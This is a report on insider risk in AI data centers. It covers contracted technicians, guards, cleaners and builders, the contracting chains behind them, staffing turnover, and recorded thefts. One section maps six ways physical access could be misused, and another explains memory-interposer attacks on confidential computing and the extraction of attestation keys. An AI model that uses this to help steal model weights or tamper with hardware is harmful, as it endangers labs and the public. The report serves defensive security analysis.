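# Contracted technicians, remote hands and facility staff as insiders in AI data centers

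## The people who work in a GPU hall and who employs them

Companies train and run large AI models in data centers, buildings that supply thousands of computers with power, cooling and network connections. The GPU hall is the room that holds the racks of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, along with the network that joins them and the storage that holds their data. People go in at all hours to replace failed parts, run cables, check pipes and clean the floor, and many of them work for someone other than the company whose models run there.

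In this report, the lab is the company that trains frontier AI models and wants to keep them secret. The operator runs the building and controls who enters it. A lab can be its own operator, but labs also rent. In colocation, a customer rents space, power and cooling for its own servers in a building that another company runs. The customer's engineers may be far from the machines, so operators sell a service called remote hands, in which on-site staff do physical work on the customer's equipment at its request. The customer files a ticket asking the operator to install a new drive or secure a loose cable, and the operator picks the technician who does the job.

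A lab's most important secret is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published a scale of five security levels for weights, which people in the field now use as shorthand. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 covers opportunistic professional attackers, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and SL5 is meant to stop their top-priority ones.

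An insider is anyone with authorized access who could misuse it, regardless of who employs them. A cleaner with a badge is an insider, and so is an engineer on the lab's payroll. A related term from computer science is the trusted computing base, which means everything that must behave correctly for a system to stay secure. Textbooks usually mean hardware and software by this, but in a GPU hall the people belong in it too, since the software depends on machines that a technician can physically open. Security engineers try to keep a trusted computing base small, which is hard in a data center because so many people walk through it.

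In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). That category includes both outsiders and insiders, so the result doesn't show how much of the concern is about people with authorized access.

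### The jobs

Repair technicians spend the most time among the racks. With tens of thousands of processors in a building, something is nearly always broken, and crews work day and night. For example, the staffing firm TEKsystems advertised for a *Level 4 Data Center Technician* at Fairwater, Microsoft's AI campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The technician installs GPU and network racks and does "break-fix" repairs, working from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Sundays, Mondays, Tuesdays and every other Wednesday. The advertisement's title includes the words "A Side Day", which implies that a night crew and a B side cover the remaining hours.

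A repair technician may work for the operator or for an agency, and sometimes both hire in the same town. In Moncks Corner, South Carolina, where Google has a data center, Akkodis' *Data Center Technician (Junior)* offers contract work that includes taking apart failed computers, filling and emptying racks, and carrying parts between workstations. Google also hires technicians directly, and its *Data Center Technician II* (2026) opened to applicants at the end of August 2026.

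Other workers receive spare parts at the loading dock, store them, and handle the old components on their way out. Contractors appear to have done this work at an address on Meta's campus in Prineville, Oregon. Ziegler (2026), in *Prineville data center with connection to Meta will lay off 66*, reported that the IT services company Milestone Technologies gave notice in 2026 that it would lay off 66 people there because a client's contract was ending, and that most of them were "data center logistics associates". These workers may seldom need to enter the GPU hall, but they handle the equipment that goes into it.

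Cabling crews install the fiber that connects the racks and plug in the optics, small modules that turn electrical signals into light. They need access to the GPU hall, the cable routes above or below it, and the rooms where outside telecom lines enter the building. They do most of their work in the weeks before a hall opens and smaller jobs afterwards when links fail or the network changes. TEKsystems' *Data Center Technician* (2026) describes a traveling "Tiger Team" for a Google project to replace older copper cabling with fiber across the country. Its members are among the first on site at new Google buildings, stay for the initial six to eight weeks, and earn $30 to $35 an hour.

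Cabling and repair work overlap. TEKsystems' *Secret Cleared -- Data Center Technician* covers both installing racks, patch cables and optics and replacing defective equipment under one contract. Some labs keep the most sensitive fiber work for their own staff. SpaceXAI's *Data Center Operations Technician (MMR/MDF & Fiber Infrastructure)* (2026) is a direct-hire job in Southaven, Mississippi. The MMR and MDF are the rooms where carriers' lines meet the building's network.

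Manufacturers' field engineers come when site staff cannot fix a machine or need help starting up a new product. They work for the company that built the server, switch or cooling unit, or for one of its service partners. They need access to the GPU hall to work on the machine, and they often bring their own diagnostic tools. Their visits are frequent in a new system's first months and occasional after that. The operator has little say over which engineer arrives, because few people know the product well enough and the warranty may require one of them to do the work.

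Electricians and mechanics mostly work outside the hall, among the switchgear, batteries, generators, pumps and chillers. Liquid cooling has changed this somewhat, because newer AI racks carry coolant to the chips, which brings the pipework and the people who maintain it to the servers. Someone inspects the plant every day, and outside specialists come in at planned intervals for heavier maintenance. Operators often keep at least some of the daily work in-house. Google's *Data Center Facilities Technician, Electrical* (2026), for example, describes a job at Google itself. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) lists electricians and cooling specialists among the permanent jobs at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, alongside server technicians and security staff, but does not specify who will employ them.

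Vendors of control systems maintain the software and small computers that run chillers, breakers, fire suppression and door locks. Their engineers need access to the plant rooms and the control room, but rarely to the GPU hall. They visit to commission systems, upgrade them and fix faults. Some work only remotely, from their own offices, so they have insider access without ever passing a guard. A former White House cyber official told Bloomberg Government that an outsider who broke into these systems could shut down every computer in the building.

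Guards are on site around the clock. They staff the gate, lobby and camera room and patrol the corridors and often the halls, so few people on site have wider access. They are also among the workers most likely to be contractors. Microsoft's leaflet on its North Carolina data centers (2025) lists "security contractors" as one of the standard categories of operations job. A contractor, SOC, provides the guards at xAI's sites in Memphis and Mississippi, and SOC's *Director, Security Force Operations* (2026) makes SOC's manager responsible for recruiting, vetting, training and assigning them. xAI also has its own security staff. The job in its *Security Specialist* involves responding to incidents with the site guards and periodically inspecting "data hall equipment and personnel".

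Cleaners come on a fixed schedule, often at quiet hours. General crews clean the offices and corridors, while specialist firms clean the GPU halls because dust harms the equipment. Cleaners normally work for a facility-management company or one of its subcontractors. The City of Janesville, Wisconsin, lists facility management, food service, landscaping and security as data center jobs that companies fill through contractors. Cooks and landscapers pass through the outer gate but have no reason to enter a GPU hall.

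Builders are the last group, and they often remain after the first hall goes live because construction on a campus rarely stops then. Microsoft (2026) reports that its first building at Fairwater is fully operational and that work on a second, next to it, will continue until 2028. For about two years, steelworkers and pipe-layers will share a campus with a running AI supercomputer. They normally have no reason to enter the live building, but they share roads and gates with it, and some dig to install utilities near those that serve it. They work for general contractors and layers of subcontractors. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) found that the firms at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, ranged from DPR Construction, a lead contractor, to a local glass company.

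### From the lab down to the worker

Three companies can stand between an AI lab and a worker in the GPU hall: the operator, a service firm that the operator pays to maintain or guard the site, and a staffing agency that supplies the service firm with people. Companies seldom publish the whole chain, but parts of it are visible at different sites. At the upper end, OpenAI will use a Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and Vantage is developing the campus, according to *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026), an entry in the research organization Epoch AI's catalog of AI data centers. At the lower end, Microsoft contracted with TEKsystems, which hired the technicians at Fairwater, according to TMJ4's *Microsoft data center layoffs leave workers stunned after relocating for tech jobs*.

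Each company in the chain knows something different about the worker. The agency knows the most, because it has interviewed the person, holds their identity documents and bank details, and usually runs or buys the background check. It may know very little about the machines. The service firm keeps the roster, so it knows who is on which shift, but it relies on the agency for the worker's history. The operator issues the badge, so it has the worker's name, a photograph and a record of every door the badge has opened.

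The lab is furthest from these workers. If it rents, its contract is with the operator, and for an ordinary remote-hands job it may see only a ticket number and the time of completion. If it wants the workers' names, or the right to approve who is sent, it has to get that into the contract. A lab that runs its own building issues the badges, so it always has the names, though an agency may still have chosen the people.

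There is some evidence that the company at the top of a contracting chain can lack even basic facts about the workers. Searchlight New Mexico reported that Oracle could not track a place of residence for the vast majority of more than 2,100 workers at Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus under construction for Oracle and OpenAI. The issue was local hiring promises, and the missing data does not show that nobody had checked these workers. Their direct employers may well have had the addresses that Oracle lacked.

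Similarly, an electrician at the Abilene site told Chow that it had undocumented workers. The developer, Crusoe, replied that it hires only people with the right to work in the United States. Oracle responded in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026) that construction employers on the site must verify workers' eligibility as the law requires. Whichever account is right, Oracle's assurance depends on checks that other companies make.

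The chain of contractors can also run through a competitor. Epoch AI (2026) lists Colossus 1 in Memphis as owned by SpaceXAI, the current name of Elon Musk's AI company, and used by Anthropic. SOC advertised for a manager of the Memphis guard force in January 2026, but the guard contract may have changed by June, the date of Epoch's entry. If it had not, Anthropic's work ran in a data center protected by guards whom a rival lab's contractor had recruited and vetted.

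Service firms work for many operators at once. Bloomberg Government described Salute, which supplies guards and other services from construction through daily operation, as serving 80% of data center operators globally. An operator counts as a customer whether it has hired Salute for one site or fifty, and for any kind of service, so the figure doesn't measure Salute's share of buildings or workers. If the figure is roughly right, a lab that moves from one colocation operator to another may still have the same contractor, with the same hiring practices.

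American labor law has not settled how much responsibility a client has for workers like these. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google and its subcontractor Accenture Flex must bargain as joint employers with a union of writers and design analysts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google had argued that it was not their employer, and the ruling lets it take the question to court. The case does not involve data center technicians, but a client that fears being ruled a joint employer has a reason to keep its distance from a contractor's staff, even though good security generally calls for closer involvement with them.

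### Google's contracted technicians

The most detailed reporting on contracted data center technicians dates from 2021 and concerns Google, which may have changed its terms since. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics (DCD) spent six months interviewing Google employees and current and former contractors. The technicians worked for Modis, part of the staffing group Adecco. In the United States, Modis gave them three-month contracts and usually told them only at the very end whether they would get another. After two years they had to leave, and they could not reapply for at least six months. They usually earned $15 an hour, and a former technician said Google's own employees earned twice as much.

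Google employees told DCD that contractors made up a large part of the workforce at every site they knew, and that Modis staff filled nearly all the most junior technician posts. *The 2nd-Tier Lives of Google Data Center Contractors* (Kramer, 2021), an investigation for the technology news site Protocol, also found that Google and Modis made technicians quit every two years. The two accounts differ on pay. The contractors in Kramer's investigation loved the "good pay and engaging work" but resented the forced unemployment and second-class status.

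The two-year limit at Google was probably meant to prevent a case like Microsoft's, according to DCD. In 2000 long-term temporary workers won about $100 million from Microsoft after arguing that they had in effect become permanent employees. The limit also complicates security. A Google employee who trained contractors said newcomers took about a month to reach a basic level and another month or two to work with confidence. By then their first contract was ending. If nobody may stay longer than two years, a single post passes through at least five people in a decade. Each needs a new check and a new badge, and each leaves knowing the layout and routines of the floor.

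The arrangement also made it harder for Google to learn about trouble from contractors. DCD reported that contractors had standing instructions not to talk to Google employees about anything beyond the job at hand, and not to contact Google's human resources department or its whistleblower lines. A technician who noticed a colleague doing something odd would have had to report it to Modis.

Managers also cited security in what turned out to be a labor dispute. Shannon Wait, a Modis technician at Moncks Corner, complained on Facebook in early 2021 after Google would not replace a contractor's broken water bottle. The next day, guards took her off the data center floor, and Modis managers told her by video that the post was a security risk and suspended her. Her union brought a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, and she got her job back. Computer Weekly's *Union claims Google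 datacentre contractors in US face repercussions* reports that in October 2022 the same union claimed two Allied Universal guards at Google data centers in the Carolinas had lost their security clearances after joining a campaign for benefits. This account comes only from the union.

Modis now trades as Akkodis, and the junior post it advertises in Moncks Corner pays $20.85 to $22.85 an hour, or about $43,000 to $48,000 a year full-time. Google offers $73,500 to $103,000 plus shares for a *Data Center Technician II* on its own payroll in the same town. Google's post is more senior, so the difference is not a fair measure of the pay gap between contractors and employees. Staff had told DCD that contractors would soon take over the second grade of technician as well. Google was still hiring directly at that grade in August 2026, which suggests the takeover was not complete.

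### How many people, and for how long

Companies publish headcounts mainly to show local residents how many jobs a data center will bring, and they present the figures to suit that purpose. The sources for the best-known campuses are Microsoft for Fairwater, an Oracle fact sheet (2025) for Abilene, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* for Hyperion.

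| Campus | Construction workforce | Lasting jobs on site | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, first building (Microsoft) | Nearly 10,000 people over two years | Nearly 550 in June 2026 | Microsoft |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | More than 6,400 a day in September 2025 | Nearly 1,700 expected, including a nearby expansion | Oracle |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 7,500 jobs | 1,000 expected | Louisiana Economic Development |

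At every site the builders far outnumber the people who stay. The ratio is about 18 to 1 at Fairwater and between 7 and 8 to 1 at Hyperion, but the rows are not directly comparable, because Microsoft's 10,000 includes everyone who contributed over two years, while Oracle's 6,400 is the number on site on a given day. A security team has to check everyone who enters over the life of the project, and a count from even the busiest day leaves some of them out. In an earlier leaflet on its Wisconsin sites, Microsoft (2025) expected about 2,960 construction jobs at peak activity, and more than three times as many people eventually worked on the first building alone.

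Something similar is probably true at Abilene. By mid-2026 Oracle's figure was some 8,000 people, as given to Chow, or "up to 9,000 workers onsite to date", as Souders put it. If more than 6,400 were already coming every day in September 2025, a total of 8,000 or 9,000 for the whole project would mean that hardly anyone had left, which seems unlikely on a building site. It is more likely that the figures describe the busiest period and that the number of different people who have been on the site is larger.

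Microsoft's forecasts of permanent jobs also combine employees with contractors. It expected about 500 "full-time employees and contractors" at the first Fairwater building by the end of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Microsoft had forecast 791 employees and contractors in its Texas data centers by the same date. These forecasts don't show how many of the workers Microsoft will employ directly, which is more useful for assessing insider risk than the total.

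AI campuses need far more permanent staff than older data centers. Microsoft puts staffing at about 50 employees for a typical building in North Carolina and nearly 550 at Fairwater. In December 2025, Meta expected Hyperion to employ 5,000 construction workers at its peak and create more than 500 permanent jobs. By July 2026, after Meta enlarged the project, the state put those figures at 7,500 and 1,000.

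The people who install the computers fall between the builders and the permanent staff, and they tend to be hard to see in the published counts. On February 25, 2026, TEKsystems emailed technicians at Fairwater that not enough work remained for a team of their size and that it was cutting the team "effective immediately". One of them had spent his savings on moving from the East Coast in January and had worked for four weeks, and another had worked for a month. Asked about the layoffs, Microsoft told TMJ4 that the work at Mount Pleasant, like any construction project, involved subcontractors with planned, limited-term employment.

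Microsoft thus treats these technicians as part of the construction. Yet they did data center work, and the installation jobs that TEKsystems advertises for the site involve GPU and network racks. Microsoft brought the equipment online in April, some weeks after the technicians had left, so they were unlikely to have been near any model weights. But they could have affected the condition of the hardware before the weights arrived. A screening policy that sorts people into "construction" and "operations" could easily put installers in the wrong group.

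Large crews also return when a data center is upgraded. The City of Janesville tells residents that data centers upgrade continuously and so need engineers and electricians more often than conventional facilities do. Each new generation of processors needs new racks, cabling and often pipework, installed in a building where other halls may be running.

### Hiring and turnover

These employers all compete for the same people. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and studies the industry, surveys operators every year. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, a statistically significant increase from 46% in 2025. A third had trouble keeping staff, and 28% had lost people to competitors. Operators most often reported skills gaps among electrical staff and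 junior operations staff, both at 38%, and the electrical figure has risen 13 percentage points since 2023. The survey team believes large AI sites make the shortage worse because big new projects need more people and hotter racks need different skills.

At the end of 2026, the situation is much the same in the United States, where half of data center technician vacancies stay open for more than a month, according to *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026). An operator that struggles to fill vacancies has less room to turn down a doubtful applicant and more reason to call an agency.

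Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025) reports a separate survey that asked managers at colocation companies and enterprise operators (organizations that run data centers for their own use) which jobs had the highest turnover. Among colocation respondents, 44% named junior and mid-level operations staff, compared with 27% of enterprise respondents. These figures are shares of managers who named the job, and actual turnover rates could be quite different. *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis* (Weinschenk, 2025), an account of the same survey, also describes turnover in this group as significantly higher at colocation companies, which were recruiting more heavily from high schools and universities and then losing many of the recruits.

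Colocation sites also tend to lose newer staff than enterprise sites do. About half of colocation respondents said that the people who had left in the past year had typically stayed two years or less, compared with 29% of enterprise respondents. Enterprise respondents were twice as likely to report losing someone with five to ten years' service, and more than five times as likely to report losing someone with over ten. Weinschenk thinks many of these people are retiring.

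On this evidence, a colocation tenant should expect to see more unfamiliar people around its racks than a company that runs its own building. The samples are small, however. Only 82 colocation respondents and 120 enterprise respondents answered the question on length of service, and the enterprises surveyed are more likely to be banks or telecom companies than AI labs. A lab that has just opened its first campus has no ten-year veterans and must fill hundreds of posts at once from the same short supply of technicians and electricians as everyone else.

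## What physical access allows, and what insiders have done with it

A person with a badge for a GPU hall could misuse that access in six main ways: removing storage, substituting a part, attaching a device to a server or cable, disrupting power or cooling, admitting someone else, or observing and reporting. Most of these require little technical skill from the insider, because an accomplice outside can do the difficult work before or after the visit. How much they yield depends mostly on how the lab protects its data.

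Little evidence exists on how feasible such attacks are. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and asked security experts to score how feasible each one was for attackers of different strengths. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and recruiting insiders. They still generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The estimates in the table are therefore rough, and the layout of a particular building could change any of them.

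### What each kind of access makes possible

| Misuse | Skill the insider needs | Time and visits | Outside help | Jobs that could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing storage | Low | Minutes, one visit | Someone who can get the key, if the lab encrypts its drives | Repair technicians, parts and logistics staff, field engineers |
| Substituting a part | Moderate, similar to a normal repair | Up to an hour or so, one visit | Extensive: specialists have to prepare the part | Repair technicians, installers, field engineers, parts staff |
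| Attaching a device | Low to moderate | Minutes, sometimes with a second visit to collect it | Extensive, unless an off-the-shelf device is enough | Repair technicians, cablers, field engineers; cleaners and guards where equipment is exposed |
| Disrupting power or cooling | Low for a short stoppage, high for lasting damage | Minutes, one visit or none | Little | Electricians, mechanics, control-system vendors |
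| Admitting someone else | None | Minutes, one visit or several | The visitor does all the technical work | Guards, and anyone whose badge opens the hall |
| Observing and reporting | Low | Normal shifts over weeks or months | Someone who knows what to ask for | Everyone, including cleaners and builders |

Repair technicians and parts staff are well placed to remove storage drives because they handle failed ones as part of their job. RAND cites several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. An insider has to know which of thousands of drives is worth taking, and a missing drive is easy to notice if somebody counts. But the theft requires no special equipment and takes only one visit.

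Substituting a part takes much more preparation. The insider installs a component that looks like the original but does something extra, such as passing data to an outsider. Installing it may be no harder than an ordinary repair, but designing it takes specialist engineers and probably a copy of the same equipment to practice on, because the part has to work in one particular server and pass the lab's checks. This is therefore mainly a method for states. One of those checks is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the hardware and firmware it is running. Attestation can catch some substitutions after a repair, but it may miss a part that does not report its own identity.

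An attacker can also tamper with a part before it reaches the data hall, so the person who installs it may not know it is compromised. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that this can happen to cables, cooling and power systems as well as computer hardware. Installers and loading-dock staff have similar opportunities to tamper with equipment before the model weights arrive.

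Attaching a device can be much cheaper. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Other devices copy the traffic on a network cable. An attacker might also attach a device to a server's management controller, a small built-in computer used to restart and repair the machine remotely. A cabler or repair technician has a reason to work near all of this equipment, while a cleaner or guard would have to step outside their normal duties.

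Getting the data out is harder for the attacker. A device might send it over the lab's own network or by radio, or the insider might come back to collect it, but the lab could notice any of these. Isolating the network helps but is not fully reliable. An expert told RAND that unintended communication with the internet occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that were supposed to have no internet connection.

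Disrupting power or cooling is the easiest of the six to do crudely. Anyone who can reach a breaker or valve can probably stop part of a hall. The damage may be modest, because a training run saves its progress at intervals, so the lab usually loses only the work since the last save and the time it takes to restart. Damaging many machines at once would require knowing the plant and its safety systems well. Electricians, mechanics and control-system engineers have that knowledge, and some vendors could act remotely.

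An outage can also be a step toward theft. RAND describes attackers who disrupt an important service, expecting staff to bypass some defenses in the rush to restore it. Staff might, for example, connect debugging equipment to a system they normally keep isolated. An urgent failure is also one of the main reasons an unfamiliar field engineer would arrive at a data center with diagnostic tools, and a supervisor would let them in quickly.

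An insider needs only a badge and a willingness to use it to let someone else in. The intruder brings the skill and equipment, so a poorly paid guard can be as useful to an attacker as an experienced engineer. The insider takes a personal risk, since badge records and cameras may show who opened the door. RAND lists several ways to obtain this kind of help, including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. Placement is a concern for an operator that has to fill hundreds of posts through agencies.

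Observing and reporting leaves the least trace, because the insider does nothing outside the job. A cleaner or builder can learn how many racks a hall has, when shifts change, which doors stick and which rooms have extra guards. That information would help someone plan any of the other five. A rival company or state might also want to know a cluster's size and type, even if it plans nothing further.

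Some of a lab's secrets are also small enough to remember. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, algorithmic secrets can be "just a couple lines of code", and a thief can use them to plan better-informed sabotage. A technician would rarely see such code, so these secrets are mainly at risk from the lab's own researchers and engineers. But a diagram on a wall or an unlocked screen could reveal something useful to someone who knew what to look for.

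### What stands between a technician and the weights

Inside a data center, the weights exist as files on drives and as numbers in the memory of the GPUs running the model, and each form has its own protection.

If the lab encrypts its drives, someone who steals one still needs the key to read it. RAND's benchmark for SL2 has the lab keep all its keys in a dedicated key management system, so that a stolen drive does not come with its key. A common weakness is a copy of the model that the security team does not know about. Training runs leave intermediate versions behind, and researchers make temporary copies that they forget to delete. RAND warns that such copies may have less protection than the main one. A technician who happened to remove a drive with a forgotten, unencrypted copy would have the model without needing a key.

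GPU memory holds its contents only while it has power. When a technician shuts down a server and removes a failed GPU, the weights in its memory normally disappear within seconds, so the most common kind of repair carries fairly little risk of exposing them. Someone who wants to read the weights from memory has to do so while the machine is running.

Large models are also too big for a single GPU. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in a single byte, would take up one terabyte. Spread evenly across the 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's large racks, that is about 14 gigabytes per GPU. Someone who read the memory of one GPU would get about a seventieth of the model, and that fraction would not run. This protection applies only to memory, because the GPUs load their shares from a storage system that must hold the whole model, even if it spreads the files across several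 drives.

One terabyte fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket, and copying it at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. Labs don't usually publish the size of their best models, and some may be several times larger or use two bytes per parameter, but even ten terabytes would fit on one large data center drive.

Model weights are hard to steal over a network because they are so large, but their size offers almost no protection against someone who can carry them out on a drive in readable form. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and because so much data is hard to send out unnoticed. If a lab limited all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, sending a terabyte would take more than 11 days even if the thief used the whole connection, but the limit wouldn't affect someone who walked out with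 a drive.

The large size of model weights protects them against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers what a computer is doing from its power use, electromagnetic emissions or other physical effects. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way because the data comes out too slowly. At an illustrative rate of one kilobyte per second, a terabyte would take almost 32 years.

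An encryption key is far smaller, commonly 32 bytes, and would take about a thirtieth of a second to extract at the same speed. In practice, extracting a key can require many repeated measurements, but RAND still regards side channels as an effective way to get one. With the key, the insider can steal encrypted drives and read them. A lab therefore has to protect its keys at least as well as its weights. IAPS believes that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, and that independent researchers have trouble checking because the chip designs are secret.

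### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Encrypted storage does not protect weights while they are in use, because a processor needs them in readable form to calculate with them. Confidential computing tries to close this gap. Processor features encrypt data in main memory and decrypt it only inside the chip, so the machine's owner and administrators cannot read it. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel sells two versions, SGX and TDX, AMD sells SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has a related feature for GPUs.

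Before a lab sends weights or keys to a distant machine, it can demand attestation, a signed statement that the machine has a genuine chip with the expected protections turned on. The signature depends on a secret key inside the machine. Attestation seems to be what a lab needs when it rents computers in someone else's building, since it can check the machine without trusting the people around it.

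In 2025, university researchers published three attacks that undermined this for anyone who could open the server.

| Attack | Researchers | Equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Second-hand electronics | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | A custom module costing less than 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory |
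| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Cheap off-the-shelf electronics | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory |

WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM all use an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted data as it passes, while Battering RAM makes different memory addresses lead to the same physical location. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the design choice to encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes.

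Deterministic encryption lets an observer learn from repetition without breaking the encryption. Suppose a clerk writes answers in a secret code, and "yes" on the first line always becomes the same symbol. Anyone who has learned that symbol can recognize the answer there without knowing how the code works. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the result of the Georgia Tech and Purdue work as a dictionary that translates encrypted values back into readable ones.

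Equipment for watching memory traffic proved cheaper than expected. Earlier work had put its price at around $170,000, and the TEE.fail researchers set out to show that this was far too high. Physical attacks can also be quick. With WireTap, researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

KU Leuven says Battering RAM works if the attacker has "limited physical access to a server's motherboard", so the attacker must be able to open the machine as well as enter the building. Repair technicians and manufacturers' engineers open servers every day, but a guard or cleaner who did so would look out of place. The attacker also needs time for the equipment to work, which is harder to get in a hall with cameras and colleagues than in a laboratory. The insider would not have to be an expert in cryptography,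 since someone else could build the equipment and analyze the results. The realistic attacker is therefore probably a repair technician or field engineer with a skilled partner outside.

A stolen attestation key may be more useful to the attacker than anything they read directly from memory. With it, they can make a computer they control produce statements that appear to come from a genuine protected machine. If the lab's systems accept the statements, they will send the weights or the keys to that computer, and the attacker will no longer need the insider at the data center. SC Media reports that keys obtained with TEE.fail could also defeat Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs. The researchers ran GPU work outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's check.

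Intel and AMD do not plan to issue fixes, according to SC Media. Intel says its products are not designed to protect against attacks with a physical interposer, and that TEE.fail does not change this. SecurityWeek reports that Intel said the same about WireTap. Newer servers are affected too. Intel lists third-generation Xeon processors as affected by the two DDR4 attacks, and the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail.

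This position has some merit, because confidential computing still protects against a hacker or administrator who controls the server's software, and far more people can do that than can open the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, also holds that the customer does not have to trust technicians who only handle hardware that isn't running. But the customer does have to trust whoever hosts the running machine not to carry out invasive attacks. The primer argues that TEE.fail and similar results confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

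In a typical cloud, according to the primer, one company both runs the software and houses the hardware. The customer distrusts the company as the software's operator but trusts it as the hardware's host. At a colocation site, the host includes the operator's technicians, agency technicians and manufacturers' engineers. Confidential computing can remove the operator's software administrators from a lab's trusted computing base, but anyone who can open a running server or prepare one for use remains in it.

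Little had changed by late 2026. WireTap had suggested several remedies, including faster memory connections and non-deterministic encryption. Faster connections look less promising now that TEE.fail has succeeded against DDR5, which is faster than DDR4. Non-deterministic encryption would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware. Intel once sold a consumer version of SGX that resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes "is not realistic as of 2026".

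AMD has introduced selective mitigations for certain memory attacks, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). The same paper reports a new attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. An attacker can therefore get some of what they might gain by opening a server without touching it, at least on that older generation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware for protecting weights where TEE-level security is insufficient, but such hardware is still a research goal, so labs cannot buy it.

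The more practical response has been to prove which organization looks after a machine. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner signs a certificate containing the machine's unique identifier. AMD has a scheme for registered cloud providers. Sakurai's proposal works similarly on several manufacturers' chips and adds about five milliseconds to each check. With any of these, a lab can reject a computer on an attacker's own premises, even if its chip is genuine.

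These certificates offer little protection against the organization's own insiders. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines and makes the organization responsible for keeping them away, so security in effect still depends on who can enter the hall. If a technician extracted the attestation key from a machine that the operator had vouched for, the operator's certificate would still match the stolen key. The lab would keep accepting the certificate until someone discovered the theft and revoked it.

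### Recorded thefts and bribery

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light since. Several incidents resemble such theft in some respects, but most did not involve a GPU hall or the people who work in one.

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a small group in a private Discord chat gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly combined the contractor's access with information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating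 a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. Limiting the number of customers did not prevent the group from using the model, though as far as is known they did not obtain its weights.

The best-known insider case at an AI company involved an employee, former Google engineer Linwei Ding, who took trade secrets about Google's AI infrastructure while secretly tied to companies in China. DTEX (2026), which sells software for detecting insider threats, emphasizes that Ding's access was legitimate and that the warning signs would have been in downloads, uploads and changes in behavior. That kind of monitoring suits theft by an engineer working at a computer, but it may detect very little when a technician steals by removing hardware.

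In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support contractors to copy customer data, and had then demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused to pay. The contractors had no special technical skills, only routine access to valuable data and modest pay. Contracted data center technicians are in a similar position, although their access is to machines, and a buyer would usually need more from them than a few screenshots.

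Thefts of AI hardware, by contrast, are common and well documented. They rose sharply in 2026, and most reported cases happened on the road. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes an NBC investigation that identified about two dozen cargo thefts of data center components since 2025, with losses of more than $100 million since June 2026. In one case, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer turned up in a lot a few days later without its $13 million of equipment. In another, thieves took a $10 million server rack bound for Texas after someone rammed the escort and manipulated the GPS tracker.

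TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) describes similar methods used against shipments from Silicon Valley to Southern California. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* also describes such methods, adds hacking and phishing, and mentions a $38 million loss in Reno. Thieves need to know which truck to follow and when it will leave. They could learn this from a logistics worker or a hacked email account, and the published reports don't establish how often insiders helped.

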